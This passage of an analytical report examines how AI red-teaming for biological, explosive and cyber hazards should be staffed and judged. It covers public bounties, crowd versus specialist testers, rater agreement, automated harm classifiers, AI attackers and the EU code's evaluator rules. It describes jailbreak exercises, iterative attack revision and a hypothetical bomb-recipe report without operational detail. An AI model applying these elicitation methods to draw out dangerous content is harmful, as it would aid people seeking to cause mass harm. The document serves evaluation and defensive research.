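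The application forms for OpenAI's bounty ask about affiliation and experience, and a good attacker with no biology degree could presumably get in. OpenAI also advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, an expert in biological and chemical risks who would update the bounty's questions and review entries that require biological knowledge. Entrants therefore don't have to recognise a dangerous answer, which is the step where lay people fail most often.

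Such contests are a good way to find out whether a safeguard holds against known dangers, but they do not reveal new ones. The confidentiality agreement covers the findings as well as the prompts, so outsiders can't easily learn how many people succeeded.

Skill at attacking models may matter less for planning an actual attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND study in which teams played attackers, some with a language model and some without, and concludes that the models of the time did not make such an attack easier to plan. One extra team had experience getting past safeguards. In *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader quoted RAND's explanation that this team's skill at attacking models had made no difference and that its score came mainly from reading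 the scientific literature carefully. Another reader thought the difference in scores was enormous, but rightly called the case an anecdote, since there was only one such team.

Novices may need little skill to get past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. They inferred this from what participants wrote about their work, which may have left out refusals that people met and moved past. OpenAI counted refusals in its 2024 study and found one in about 10% of the students' conversations. An organiser who wants to know whether safeguards slow novices down should also count refusals, and record how long people spend getting round them.

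### Outsiders with an unusual idea

The best argument for looking outside a field comes from a different sort of search, the one for a way to find longitude at sea. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a solution. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, maintained that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a clock.

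InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly, publishes scientific problems that firms' own laboratories have failed to solve, and the firms pay a prize for a solution. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 such problems from 26 firms. Outsiders solved 49 of them, or about 30%, even though some of the firms had already spent years trying.

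They then surveyed people who had submitted solutions, and 320 gave complete answers. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their own field, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Each step away raised the chance of winning by about 3.3%. The effect is small, and it was no longer statistically significant when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, though they attributed this to the smaller sample. Women, whom they regarded as outsiders to the scientific establishment, did much better than men. Seven of the 32 women in the survey had won, compared with 32 of the 288 men, though seven winners are too few to give a precise estimate.

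The InnoCentive solvers came from outside the field of the problem but had scientific training. About 65% of the people surveyed had a doctorate, and another 19% had some other advanced degree. Almost three quarters of the winners built at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. A search for biological hazards modelled on InnoCentive would therefore recruit physicists, chemical engineers and veterinarians, and might well benefit from them, but the study provides no evidence for recruiting two thousand people at a convention.

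The sponsors could also check each answer. InnoCentive's staff helped every firm write down in advance what a solution had to achieve, and the firm's scientists compared the entries with those criteria without knowing who had sent them. For example, a firm that wants a compound to stabilise an enzyme can test each entry by mixing the two. Jeppesen and Lakhani regard clear criteria as essential to using an open market in this way. Parliament had also set clear criteria by specifying how accurate a method had to be.

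A red team can't check a proposed biological danger by carrying it out, so it has to ask specialists whether the idea is plausible. They are likely to judge it by what they already know, and an idea strange enough that a panel of virologists missed it may also be one the panel can't assess. Specialists could dismiss a real danger because it resembles nothing in their experience, or spend weeks on one that isn't real, and no experiment would correct either mistake.

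Accidents may be a more promising subject for outsiders than weapons. Zhang and colleagues warn of harm from well-meaning but careless people as well as malicious ones. Suppose a poultry farmer tells a chatbot that several of her hens have died overnight, and it suggests selling the others before the price falls. She would know that selling them could spread an infection to other farms, and any vet could confirm it in a minute. A panel of weapons experts might never have thought to ask. In cases like this one, where an outsider knows the situation and a panel member can check the answer, the outsider's contribution resembles those Jeppesen and Lakhani studied.

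### The case against opening the search

An open search for biological hazards could cause harm. Participants might obtain dangerous information and use it or pass it on, and publishing the tasks would show everyone which questions specialists consider worth asking.

The first danger is smaller than it sounds because anyone can already question a released model at home. OpenAI found in its 2024 study that more dangerous material was available online than it had realised. Opening the search adds risk mainly when participants get something other users lack, such as a model that doesn't refuse, a briefing on what matters, or marks for their answers. Marks may be the most dangerous of the three, and organisers could easily overlook them. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial often couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one, but a participant who wins a prize for accuracy learns from an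 expert that their answer is right.

InnoCentive's figures suggest how many people an open call might expose to a problem's details for each useful entry. During Jeppesen and Lakhani's study, 14,659 people downloaded the full details of at least one problem and 993 submitted a solution, so nearly fourteen people downloaded a problem and submitted nothing for each person who submitted something. That doesn't matter if the problem is how to stabilise an enzyme, but it could if the details would help someone cause severe harm.

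Because of this danger, OpenAI limited the size of its 2024 study, although it knew that more participants would have made the results clearer. It reasoned that every repetition would expose a new group of people, and that other developers would run similar studies. If six developers each tested 100 new people on each of three models a year, 1,800 more people would practise these tasks every year. Developers could share one trial, but at present each has its own model and timetable.

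The results of these studies, like the tasks, can be an information hazard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reporting how well novices do may draw attention to what is possible. They published because concealing the results would have left governments and biosecurity specialists unprepared, and they omitted any practical detail. Soice and colleagues also published, judging that the pathogens their students had discussed were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if somebody released one.

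Keeping tasks secret conflicts with the advice of Feffer and colleagues to publish the instructions, or at least describe them. In biology, a description will usually be enough. OpenAI withheld its marking scheme and all its tasks except one example, but it published the number of participants, how it chose them, the time they had, the scores and the statistical tests. An outsider can find most of the study's weaknesses from those details.

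### Vetting, harmless substitutes and what they miss

Supporters of wider participation can reply that organisers can reduce these dangers without admitting only specialists. Everyone in OpenAI's 2024 study was a US citizen or permanent resident, passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. The biologists, some of whom had the unrestricted model, worked at a secure site without their phones. Each of the five tasks concerned a different process and a different agent, so nobody's answers added up to a complete plan.

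Another way to make such tests safer is to replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that requires similar skills, as Hong and colleagues did with their virus. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which people use GPT-4o to help with routine laboratory work that biology students learn anyway, such as keeping cells alive.

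Both precautions have drawbacks. People who pass a background check and agree to weeks of supervision may be more patient and careful than the people a developer fears, and may use a model differently. Because OpenAI admitted only US residents, its study can't show how GPT-4 would help someone working in another language. The bounties' application forms also favour people with a track record, which a talented outsider like John Harrison may not have.

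Harmless tasks mostly don't test a model's safeguards, since it has no reason to refuse questions about a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, and their participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. They caution against inferring from the results that a novice could set up a laboratory or complete such a project alone. An attacker would have to do both, and a model might be more or less helpful with those steps than with the tasks they measured.

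A harmless substitute also can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of, because the organiser has to know what the substitute stands for. To find such dangers, the organiser needs ideas from people whom it would hesitate to give an unrestricted model. It could collect only their ideas, using a private form to ask farmers, nurses, couriers and retired technicians to describe, in general terms, a use of the ordinary product that worries them. Specialists could then test the promising ideas themselves. The organiser would publish no list of tasks and would not tell contributors whether they were right. It would get fewer ideas, since people lose interest when nobody answers them, and it would have to pay for each submission without saying what the idea was worth.

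## Judging how severe a reported hazard is

A tester's own rating is a weak basis for deciding which hazard reports matter, because a tester who can't tell whether an answer is dangerous can't judge how dangerous it is. A developer will do better to ask five questions about each report, in the order below, and find a suitable person to answer each one.

| Check | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Is the content correct? | A specialist in the subject, or in software often a program |
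| Does it offer more than a search engine would? | Anyone patient can do the search, but a specialist has to compare the results |
| Does it remove a real obstacle? | People who know where attempts usually fail, such as laboratory staff or investigators, with evidence from novice trials |
| How many people could it harm? | A specialist in the consequences, using the developer's figures on how often users ask such things |
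| Is the hazard category new? | Whoever keeps the developer's records of earlier reports |

Judging whether a web page is as useful as the model's answer requires knowing whether the answer is right, and a correct answer that anyone could find in a minute is unlikely to remove an obstacle. Novelty comes last because it affects what the developer does next, not how many people might die. An organiser who is short of specialists may still prefer to search the web first, since this takes little effort and will settle some reports before a specialist sees them.

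The first three checks suit misuse, where somebody wants to do harm, but they need different wording for bad advice. For the ibuprofen answer, a doctor would ask whether the mistake could injure the patient, and then whether anything, such as a pharmacist's question, was likely to stop him from acting on it.

### A report about a bomb

In a hypothetical open exercise, a warehouse worker called Marek submits a transcript of a model explaining how to make a bomb and gives it the highest risk rating on the form.

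One of the developer's staff first reads the whole transcript to check that the model really answered. This takes no special knowledge and is worth doing. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that agreed to a request for a bomb and then supplied a recipe for a sauce.

Marek's transcript is about explosives, so it goes to a bomb disposal officer, who finds it broadly correct but vague at one stage. A researcher with no training in explosives spends an hour with a search engine and collects the closest pages. The officer compares them with the transcript and decides that the model saved Marek an hour at most. She adds that people who attempt this usually fail at the stage the model left vague, so the answer wouldn't get them past it.

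Such a device could kill the people in one room. The developer repeats Marek's prompt a hundred times, gets the answer four times, and checks how often users ask similar questions. Explosives are already on its list of hazard categories, though Marek's way of asking is new. The developer therefore records a failed safeguard in a known category, with little uplift. It should fix the fault but probably doesn't need to delay a release.

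Marek's rating was too high, but he was right to report the answer. If he had then asked about the vague stage and received a correct, specific reply, the officer would have judged the report far more serious, though Marek would have seen little difference between the two transcripts.

Ganguli and colleagues doubted their crowdworkers' ratings of such answers but did not have a specialist check the same transcripts to see whether the ratings were wrong.

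### How often people agree that an attack worked

They did measure how often ordinary readers agreed with one another. They randomly sampled 500 attacks on each of two versions of their largest model, one prompted to be harmless and one trained to be. Three freelance reviewers read each of the 1,000 transcripts and rated from 0 to 4 how successfully the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad".

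The researchers used Fleiss's kappa to measure how well the raters agreed. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Raters and scale | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The attacker and three reviewers, full scale from 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| The attacker and three reviewers, yes or no (3 or 4 counts as yes) | 0.49 |
| The three reviewers only, yes or no | 0.55 |

Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement. If about 35% of the attacks succeeded, as the attackers thought, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that any two reviewers disagreed about roughly one transcript in five. Agreement was a little better when the attackers' own ratings were left out, perhaps because attackers judged the results by what they had been trying to get.

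Raw percentages can make agreement look much better than it is. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots that act as counsellors, a language model's verdicts on 100 dialogues matched those of human experts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. When most items deserve the same answer, two raters will often agree by chance. For example, if two people each call nine dialogues in ten harmful at random, they will agree on about 82% of them.

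It is also easier to judge whether an attack worked than how severe the result is. Ganguli and colleagues asked participants how harmful and how actionable the answers were, found no clear pattern, and left those ratings out. Even if the ratings had agreed closely, they could have been wrong, since three reviewers who know nothing about explosives could all give Marek's transcript 4 out of 4.

### When a program does the judging

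Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that most researchers leave at least part of the judgement to software. Thirty-nine papers used a classifier, 35 used a language model as judge, and only 13 used people. Five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 did not define it.

To find out how much the choice of evaluator matters, the researchers ran eight evaluators from the reviewed papers on the same 1,040 answers. They got these answers by using a known attack method to put 520 harmful requests to each of two older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The first author also labelled every answer by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. The table shows five of the eight evaluators.

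| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

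A researcher using the HarmBench classifier would have reported that Llama-3 was the safer model, while one using OpenAI's tool would have reported the opposite. The human labels showed hardly any difference between the two models. After correction for the number of comparisons, the gap was statistically significant for OpenAI's tool but not for the HarmBench classifier.

Most of the HarmBench classifier's misses on Llama-3 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Many of the misses by OpenAI's tool occurred because it has no category for misinformation. The tool also checks the answer without the request, and it wrongly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. If Marek's model had refused his request and named what it wouldn't explain, the tool might well have flagged the refusal.

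The success rate also depended on the scoring rule. One judge rated the harm of answers from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3% for the same answers.

Large differences remained when the evaluator changed. All eight evaluators ranked a second, much stronger attack far above the first, so an organiser can rely on a rough comparison between a weak safeguard and a useless one. A difference of two or three points between models is much less reliable.

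The human labels are an imperfect standard because one person made them all. Under her written rules, an answer about weapons counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. Such a success rate therefore shows how often the model complied, and the first of the five checks still has to be done. Wan and colleagues also found that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

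### How often specialists agree about severity

Specialists sometimes agree no better than the freelancers did. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists independently rate 360 language model answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists followed the same instructions and scored each answer on eight factors. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. On one factor they agreed less often than chance would predict.

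The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and least about attention deficit disorder. Some were consistently harsher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so averaging scores from more psychiatrists would not remove the disagreement. Interviews showed that one rater put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave weight to cultural context.

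If one psychiatrist rates an answer 1 and another rates it 5, averaging the scores to 3 makes the answer look middling, which neither of them believes it is. A third rater, as in Google DeepMind's experiment, would decide the label but wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The developer should keep both scores and the reasons for them.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement. Three of six licensed clinicians rated each of 90 simulated chatbot conversations, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. All three gave the same rating about 75% of the time, and all three differed on only one of 450 ratings.

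The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it should have. One serious failure was enough to put a conversation in the worst category. They also trained together beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. All of them worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, which may have made them more alike than clinicians elsewhere.

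The two studies differ in too many ways to show that the form made the difference, but an itemised form is easy to try. Using one can't show that its items are the right ones. Three clinicians may agree that a chatbot failed to ask about suicide and still disagree about how much danger that put the user in.

### Where a program can confirm the danger

In computer security, a report often includes, as proof, a small program that carries out the attack, which anyone can run on a test machine. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, concentrated on errors in how software uses memory, partly because a standard tool can tell real errors from imagined ones. They sent 112 such bugs to the makers of Firefox, and all were real.

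Someone can report a hazard without understanding it. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning.

Reported biological hazards are hard to test quickly. An experiment can take weeks even with a harmless substitute, and using the real agent would be dangerous. International law also forbids making a biological weapon to see whether it works. The organiser therefore usually has to settle for a specialist's opinion.

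Suppose an open exercise draws 2,000 reports from the public, twenty of them real, and a specialist paid $100 an hour needs half an hour to read each one. In software, the organiser runs every attached attack automatically, which leaves 100 reports for specialists to read. That costs $5,000, or $250 for each real hazard. In biology, specialists have to read all 2,000, which costs $100,000, or $5,000 for each real hazard, and some of their verdicts will be wrong.

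A program can confirm that an attack works, but not how much it matters. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, the top two levels of severity. Outside security firms checked nearly all of them. They found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Nearly a third of the real flaws were therefore less severe than the model had estimated.

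Carlini and colleagues earlier reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level of it in 98%. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that this did not show how often the model had flagged sound code. The larger sample partly answers the objection, since about one in ten reported flaws was not real. It also suggests that the first 198 reports made the severity ratings look more accurate than they were.

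People judge severity differently partly because they are answering different questions. A security firm may consider a flaw serious in itself, while the people who maintain the software know that hardly anyone uses that part of it. Anthropic (2026) records the ratings of the model, the outside firm and the maintainer separately on the page where it tracks these flaws. Developers could do the same with red-teaming reports so that disagreements stay visible.

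### False alarms

A serious report can get lost among many trivial ones, even when each is easy to check. Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many worthless reports written with AI in 2025 that the project closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. He writes in his blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that after curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate but were much better. Between 15% and 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many of the others described ordinary bugs.

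The improvement didn't reduce the work. By late May, according to a post by Stenberg quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and his wife was worried about his hours. Anthropic's own search for flaws has also outpaced review. By 2 November 2026 its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or about one in six. The firms confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed, so thousands of the unreviewed ones are presumably real.

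If reviewers can read 40 reports a day and 2,000 are waiting in no particular order, a serious one will wait 25 days on average. An organiser can anticipate such delays when the backlog grows, duplicates increase, reviewers spend less time on each report, or reporters give nearly everything the highest rating.

Sorting the queue by the quickest checks helps, but it can also discard a report of a serious fault. To measure how often this happens, the organiser can add old transcripts with confirmed serious faults to the queue without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers miss four out of ten of these, they are probably missing a similar share of new serious reports.

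### Missed reports

A small panel can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a danger that none of its members recognise. The panel still appears to work well, because it clears reports quickly and its members seldom disagree. The automated HarmBench classifier showed a similar pattern on Llama-3. It raised few false alarms, so it would have seemed careful to anyone who looked only at those, but it missed 16 of the 26 successes.

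A panel's voting rule affects which kind of mistake it is more likely to make. Suppose three panel members judge independently, and each has a 30% chance of seeing the danger in an unusual report and a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting a harmless one.

| Rule for taking a report further | Unusual danger goes forward | Harmless reports that go forward, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three must be worried | 22% | 56 |
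| One worried member is enough | 66% | 542 |

The second rule catches three times as many unusual dangers but creates nearly ten times as much extra work. An organiser might reasonably require two votes for reports of a familiar kind and only one for those that fit no existing category, as long as uncategorised reports are rare.

Three signs suggest that a panel is dismissing too many reports. Its members reject reports as implausible without saying which of the five checks each one failed. The rejected reports come mostly from one language, profession or country. Every report the panel accepts fits a category it already knew. Whoever runs the panel can test it by giving a random sample of rejected reports to a reader from another discipline, who sees the reporter's explanation but not the panel's verdict.

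The panel should also keep the reports it rejects, because someone else may later report the same thing. Two independent reports of the same oddity are better evidence than one, though less so if both people used an AI tool to find it. Stenberg now receives detailed duplicates of a kind he thinks people could not have written on their own.

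## Dividing a budget between specialists and the public

A biologist who reads reports from the public has less time to test the model herself. Autio and colleagues recommend combining experts and the public when specialists are scarce, but leave the organiser to decide how to divide the work between the two groups.

### Ways of combining the two groups

Specialists can write scenarios and leave the testing to a crowd. For example, a pharmacist might describe a patient who has a headache and takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. She adds the rule that an answer fails if it recommends aspirin or ibuprofen, because either could cause dangerous bleeding. Three hundred lay people then play the patient in their own words, some mentioning the warfarin only in passing, and mark the answers by her rule. The rule takes her an hour to write and lets people who know no pharmacology recognise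 a dangerous answer. Ready-made material can also help testers elicit dangerous answers. Ren and colleagues cite work by Dominique and others in which prompt templates improved the performance of outside testers without expertise.

The pharmacist's rule covers only the interaction she thought of. In biology, the rule itself would also be dangerous, because anything that lets a lay person recognise a correct answer about a pathogen would let an attacker do the same.

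The public can also go first, producing transcripts for specialists to read. In its 2024 pilot, NIST collected both expert annotators' judgements and the testers' own perceptions. Organisers should keep both, because the public would not have reported the conversations that satisfied the testers but worried the annotators.

An open round can also select people for a closed one, as when the CAMLIS organisers chose their team from the pilot's highest scorers. The time-consuming work happens in the closed round. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* estimated that subject specialists and language-model experts would together need more than 100 hours with a model to understand what it can do in one field. No organiser could supervise the pilot's 457 participants for that long. For a biological search, the organiser could ask entrants to get a harmless secret out of a guarded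 model and to find the mistakes in an ordinary laboratory protocol. Few would do well at both, but the organiser could pair those who did well at one with those who did well at the other.

Kennedy and colleagues also see public exercises as a way to supply testers to small companies that build products on somebody else's model. Most people who can run expert tests on a large scale work for the AI laboratories, so these companies may otherwise just trust that the model is safe.

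Developers can also turn specialists' findings into automated tests, which spreads the cost over several versions of a model. If specialists spend 1,000 hours at $100 an hour producing a set of tests, and the developer runs it on twenty versions, the specialists cost $5,000 a version. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's AI red team methods* quotes Anthropic describing this as an iterative process, in which people explore first and automated evaluations follow. In subjects such as biological weapons the tests are sensitive, so Anthropic wanted trusted outside partners. Ahmad and colleagues add that findings may no longer hold once the developer updates the model. They would choose between human testers and existing automated tests according to how mature the tests are.

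Anthropic's June 2024 blog post *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* covers expert, automated and crowdsourced methods. According to Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024), the public methods had the longest list of benefits relative to challenges, but many of those benefits went to the participants, who learned something and got to take part. Anthropic thought these methods offered much more breadth than depth for finding faults. That breadth is still worth paying for if a participant happens to test something close to the hazard.

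### What 1,000 specialist hours can buy

In the invented biological example, 2,000 lay people tested a model and specialists read every transcript. If each person writes ten conversations and a specialist takes three minutes to read each one, the reading takes 1,000 hours. The organiser could instead use those hours to have 25 microbiologists test the model for 40 hours each. The organiser could also use a program to pass only a tenth of the transcripts to the specialists, which cuts the reading to 100 hours but misses some of the dangerous ones.

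The table uses the earlier figure of 0.108 for one microbiologist's chance of finding the hazard in 40 hours. The last two columns differ only in how many lay people think of looking for it.

| Plan | Specialist hours | Chance of a find if 1 lay person in 100 looks | Chance if 1 in 1,000 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd tests, specialists read everything | 1,000 | 96% | 27% |
| 25 specialists test, no crowd | 1,000 | 94% | 94% |
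| Crowd tests, filter loses a fifth of the dangerous transcripts | 100 | 92% | 23% |
| Crowd tests, filter loses half of them | 100 | 80% | 15% |
| Crowd tests, filter loses a fifth, and 22 specialists also test | 980 | 99% | 94% |

With no filter, the crowd's chance of a find is only two percentage points higher than that of the 25 specialists, and the gap depends on reading speed. A specialist who has to look things up may need six minutes for each transcript. At that speed, the specialists would get through half of the transcripts in 1,000 hours, and their chance of a find would drop to 80%.

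The filter saves 900 hours and loses just four points, but neither a filter nor a perfect reader can find a dangerous transcript that nobody produced. If only one lay person in a thousand thinks of looking, the crowd will probably produce no such transcript.

The hours in the table also exclude the crowd's pay. At $15 each for an hour's work, 2,000 people cost $30,000, the same as 300 specialist hours at $100. The filtered plan therefore costs as much as 400 specialist hours, which would pay for ten microbiologists who together have a 68% chance of success. The crowd is better value only if more than about one participant in 220 thinks of looking. Using volunteers would lower that threshold, though somebody would still have to recruit them and run the event.

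The strongest reason to pay for both groups is that specialists may share a blind spot, and a varied crowd contributes most when they do. If all 25 microbiologists think alike about where to look, their chance of finding the hazard falls from 94% to 50%. Combining 22 of these microbiologists with the filtered crowd gives a 96% chance if one lay person in a hundred looks in the right place, and 61% if one in a thousand does.

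An organiser can check both uncertain numbers before spending most of the money. To estimate what share of lay people look into a subject, the organiser could run the exercise with 500 of them and search the transcripts for conversations near that subject. The chance that none of the 500 will have looked is less than 1% if one person in a hundred looks, and about 61% if one in a thousand does. This works for a subject the organiser can name, such as pathogens, but would miss people who went near a danger that nobody has listed.

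The organiser can measure the filter with planted transcripts, as with human reviewers, but needs many of them for a precise estimate. If the filter drops 4 out of 20, the true loss could plausibly be between 6% and 44%, which puts the chance of a find between 83% and 95%. If it drops 20 out of 100, the plausible range for the chance of a find is 90% to 94%.

A good filter could realistically lose a fifth of the successful attacks. GPT-4o with written criteria missed about that share in the comparison by Wan and colleagues. Those attacks used openly harmful requests, and a technical answer with no obvious signs of harm may be harder to spot. A safer filter for biology would pass on every transcript about the subject, even those that looked harmless, and let the specialists judge them. It might pass more than a tenth of the transcripts, but at three minutes each the organiser can accept some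 unnecessary reviews.

One objection to having biologists read transcripts full time is that it gives them too little say in the work. Ren and colleagues cite research by Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, who found that organisations often limit domain experts to collecting data and give them little say in designing the system. A specialist who has read two thousand transcripts will have noticed which questions nobody asked, and the organiser should give her time to ask them herself.

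### What AI testers change

An AI tester is a language model, usually with a controlling program around it, that writes the attacks and sometimes judges the answers. Most of the exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed were automated. AI testers are much better at some of the four steps than at others.

AI testers are strongest at elicitation. In the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, the attacks failed when the researchers sent them as the attacking model had written them, but began to work after a program repeatedly revised each one based on the target's replies. A person could make such revisions, but not thousands of times. In the microbiologists' case, an AI tester that doubled the chance of elicitation, from 0.3 to 0.6, would raise the 25 specialists' combined chance of success from 94% to over 99%.

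OpenAI wrote in November 2024 that automated testers tended either to repeat known tactics or to produce new ones that didn't work. It tried to fix this by training an attacking model with rewards for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attempts, and reported that the resulting attacks were more varied and still effective.

Coming up with places to look is harder to automate. OpenAI used GPT-4T to brainstorm goals for the attacker, such as finding out how to steal a car, but its staff had already named the category, illicit advice. An organiser should ask a newer model for whole categories of hazard, because doing so costs almost nothing. The 2026 evidence is less encouraging, since the specialists who tested Claude Mythos 5 reported that it rarely produced ideas they considered new.

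Running the same model 2,000 times also does not replace 2,000 people. The runs share one training history, so they resemble the copies of a single best solver in Hong and Page's theorem, which all get stuck at the same place. Different instructions will vary the results somewhat, but a person has to write or choose them. Feffer and colleagues also conclude that automation does not take people out of the process.

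Recognition depends on whether anything can check the answer. A program can often check answers about software flaws. In biology, a model that outscores most virologists can be a useful second reader. But a model that gives invented quantities as confidently as real ones, as Mythos 5 did, could approve a wrong answer or dismiss a right one. If the model and a specialist disagree, the organiser needs a second specialist.

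Neither doubt nor lack of time keeps an AI tester from reporting everything it flags, so the shortage moves to reviewers, as Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed software flaws shows. An organiser who buys AI testers should therefore expect to spend more on reviewers, at least in subjects where no program can confirm a finding. Ahmad and colleagues hope that automation will let people concentrate on the most valuable areas and spend less time reading unpleasant material. That is plausible for insults and threats, which classifiers handle fairly well, but less so for pathogens.

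These results change the case for using a crowd more than the case for using specialists. An organiser no longer needs thousands of people to produce thousands of attacks on a harm already on the list. The remaining reason to invite the public is that people with different experiences may think of something that neither the specialists nor the models would.

### Who counts as qualified under the EU's code

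Developers of the most advanced models are not entirely free to choose their testers. In July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the small group of providers whose models carry what the Commission calls "systemic risk".

The chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. Most of the social harms that lay people recognise well, such as insulting stereotypes, are not among the four, although the chapter lists discriminatory bias as a possible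 source of risk.

Teams that evaluate a model must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The chapter gives three indications that somebody is qualified:

- a relevant PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed an evaluation method for the risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

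A laboratory technician with three years at the bench could therefore qualify without a doctorate, and so could the retired microbiologist who signs up from home. Someone whose only qualification is having lived with a harm would not meet any of the three indications, and neither would a talented attacker who has never worked or published in a relevant field. The list is only indicative, so a signatory could argue for including either of these two in a mixed team. None of the indications measures accuracy, so Burgman and colleagues' advice to test candidates still applies.

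Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, and secure ways of handling information. A virologist who has never evaluated a model would not meet this standard alone, but an organisation that employed her alongside experienced evaluators might. To count as independent, evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management. The chapter does not specify when fees amount to dependence, which is awkward for testing companies with only a few possible customers.

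A signatory can skip external evaluation only if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The chapter provides for more access than OpenAI gave its GPT-4 testers, who had 10 to 40 hours each. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and evaluators are expected to have the model version with the fewest safety measures where one exists. It also requires support for finding refusals that might make a model look less capable than it is, the problem that complicated GPT-6 Astra's scores.

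These standards may still change. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators, tentatively set for 15 July. The Commission planned to choose participants for their experience evaluating models or their record in AI governance. People whose only relevant experience was in public exercises would have had difficulty getting a place.

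The public does have a place in the code, mostly before and after the specialists' tests:

- While gathering background information, a signatory may use lay interviews, surveys and community consultations, including with vulnerable groups.
- After release, it may collect users' feedback, offer anonymous ways to report problems, pay bug bounties and support evaluations run by the community.
- To protect its own systems, it can run competitive bug bounties in which the public tests the parts that face the internet.

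The first two groups are optional examples, so a signatory could rely on literature reviews and expert panels beforehand and on its own monitoring afterwards, without any member of the public testing the model. The EU's advisory bodies are similarly divided. The European Commission has recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise on topics such as evaluation methods, while a separate Advisory Forum includes industry, civil society and academia.

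Evidence from ordinary use may become more important. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, discussed with signatories how information about real-world use could complement pre-release tests.

One provision addresses the secrecy that critics of OpenAI's network complained about. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, publish the criteria for choosing them, and not retaliate against them for publishing findings in good faith. Signatories may not delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the danger. Because evaluators must meet the developer's criteria, the provision protects independent specialists more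 than hobbyists.

CSET thought the chapter might influence expectations outside Europe. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) already compares the practices of eight developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in China, with the chapter's requirements for evaluators.

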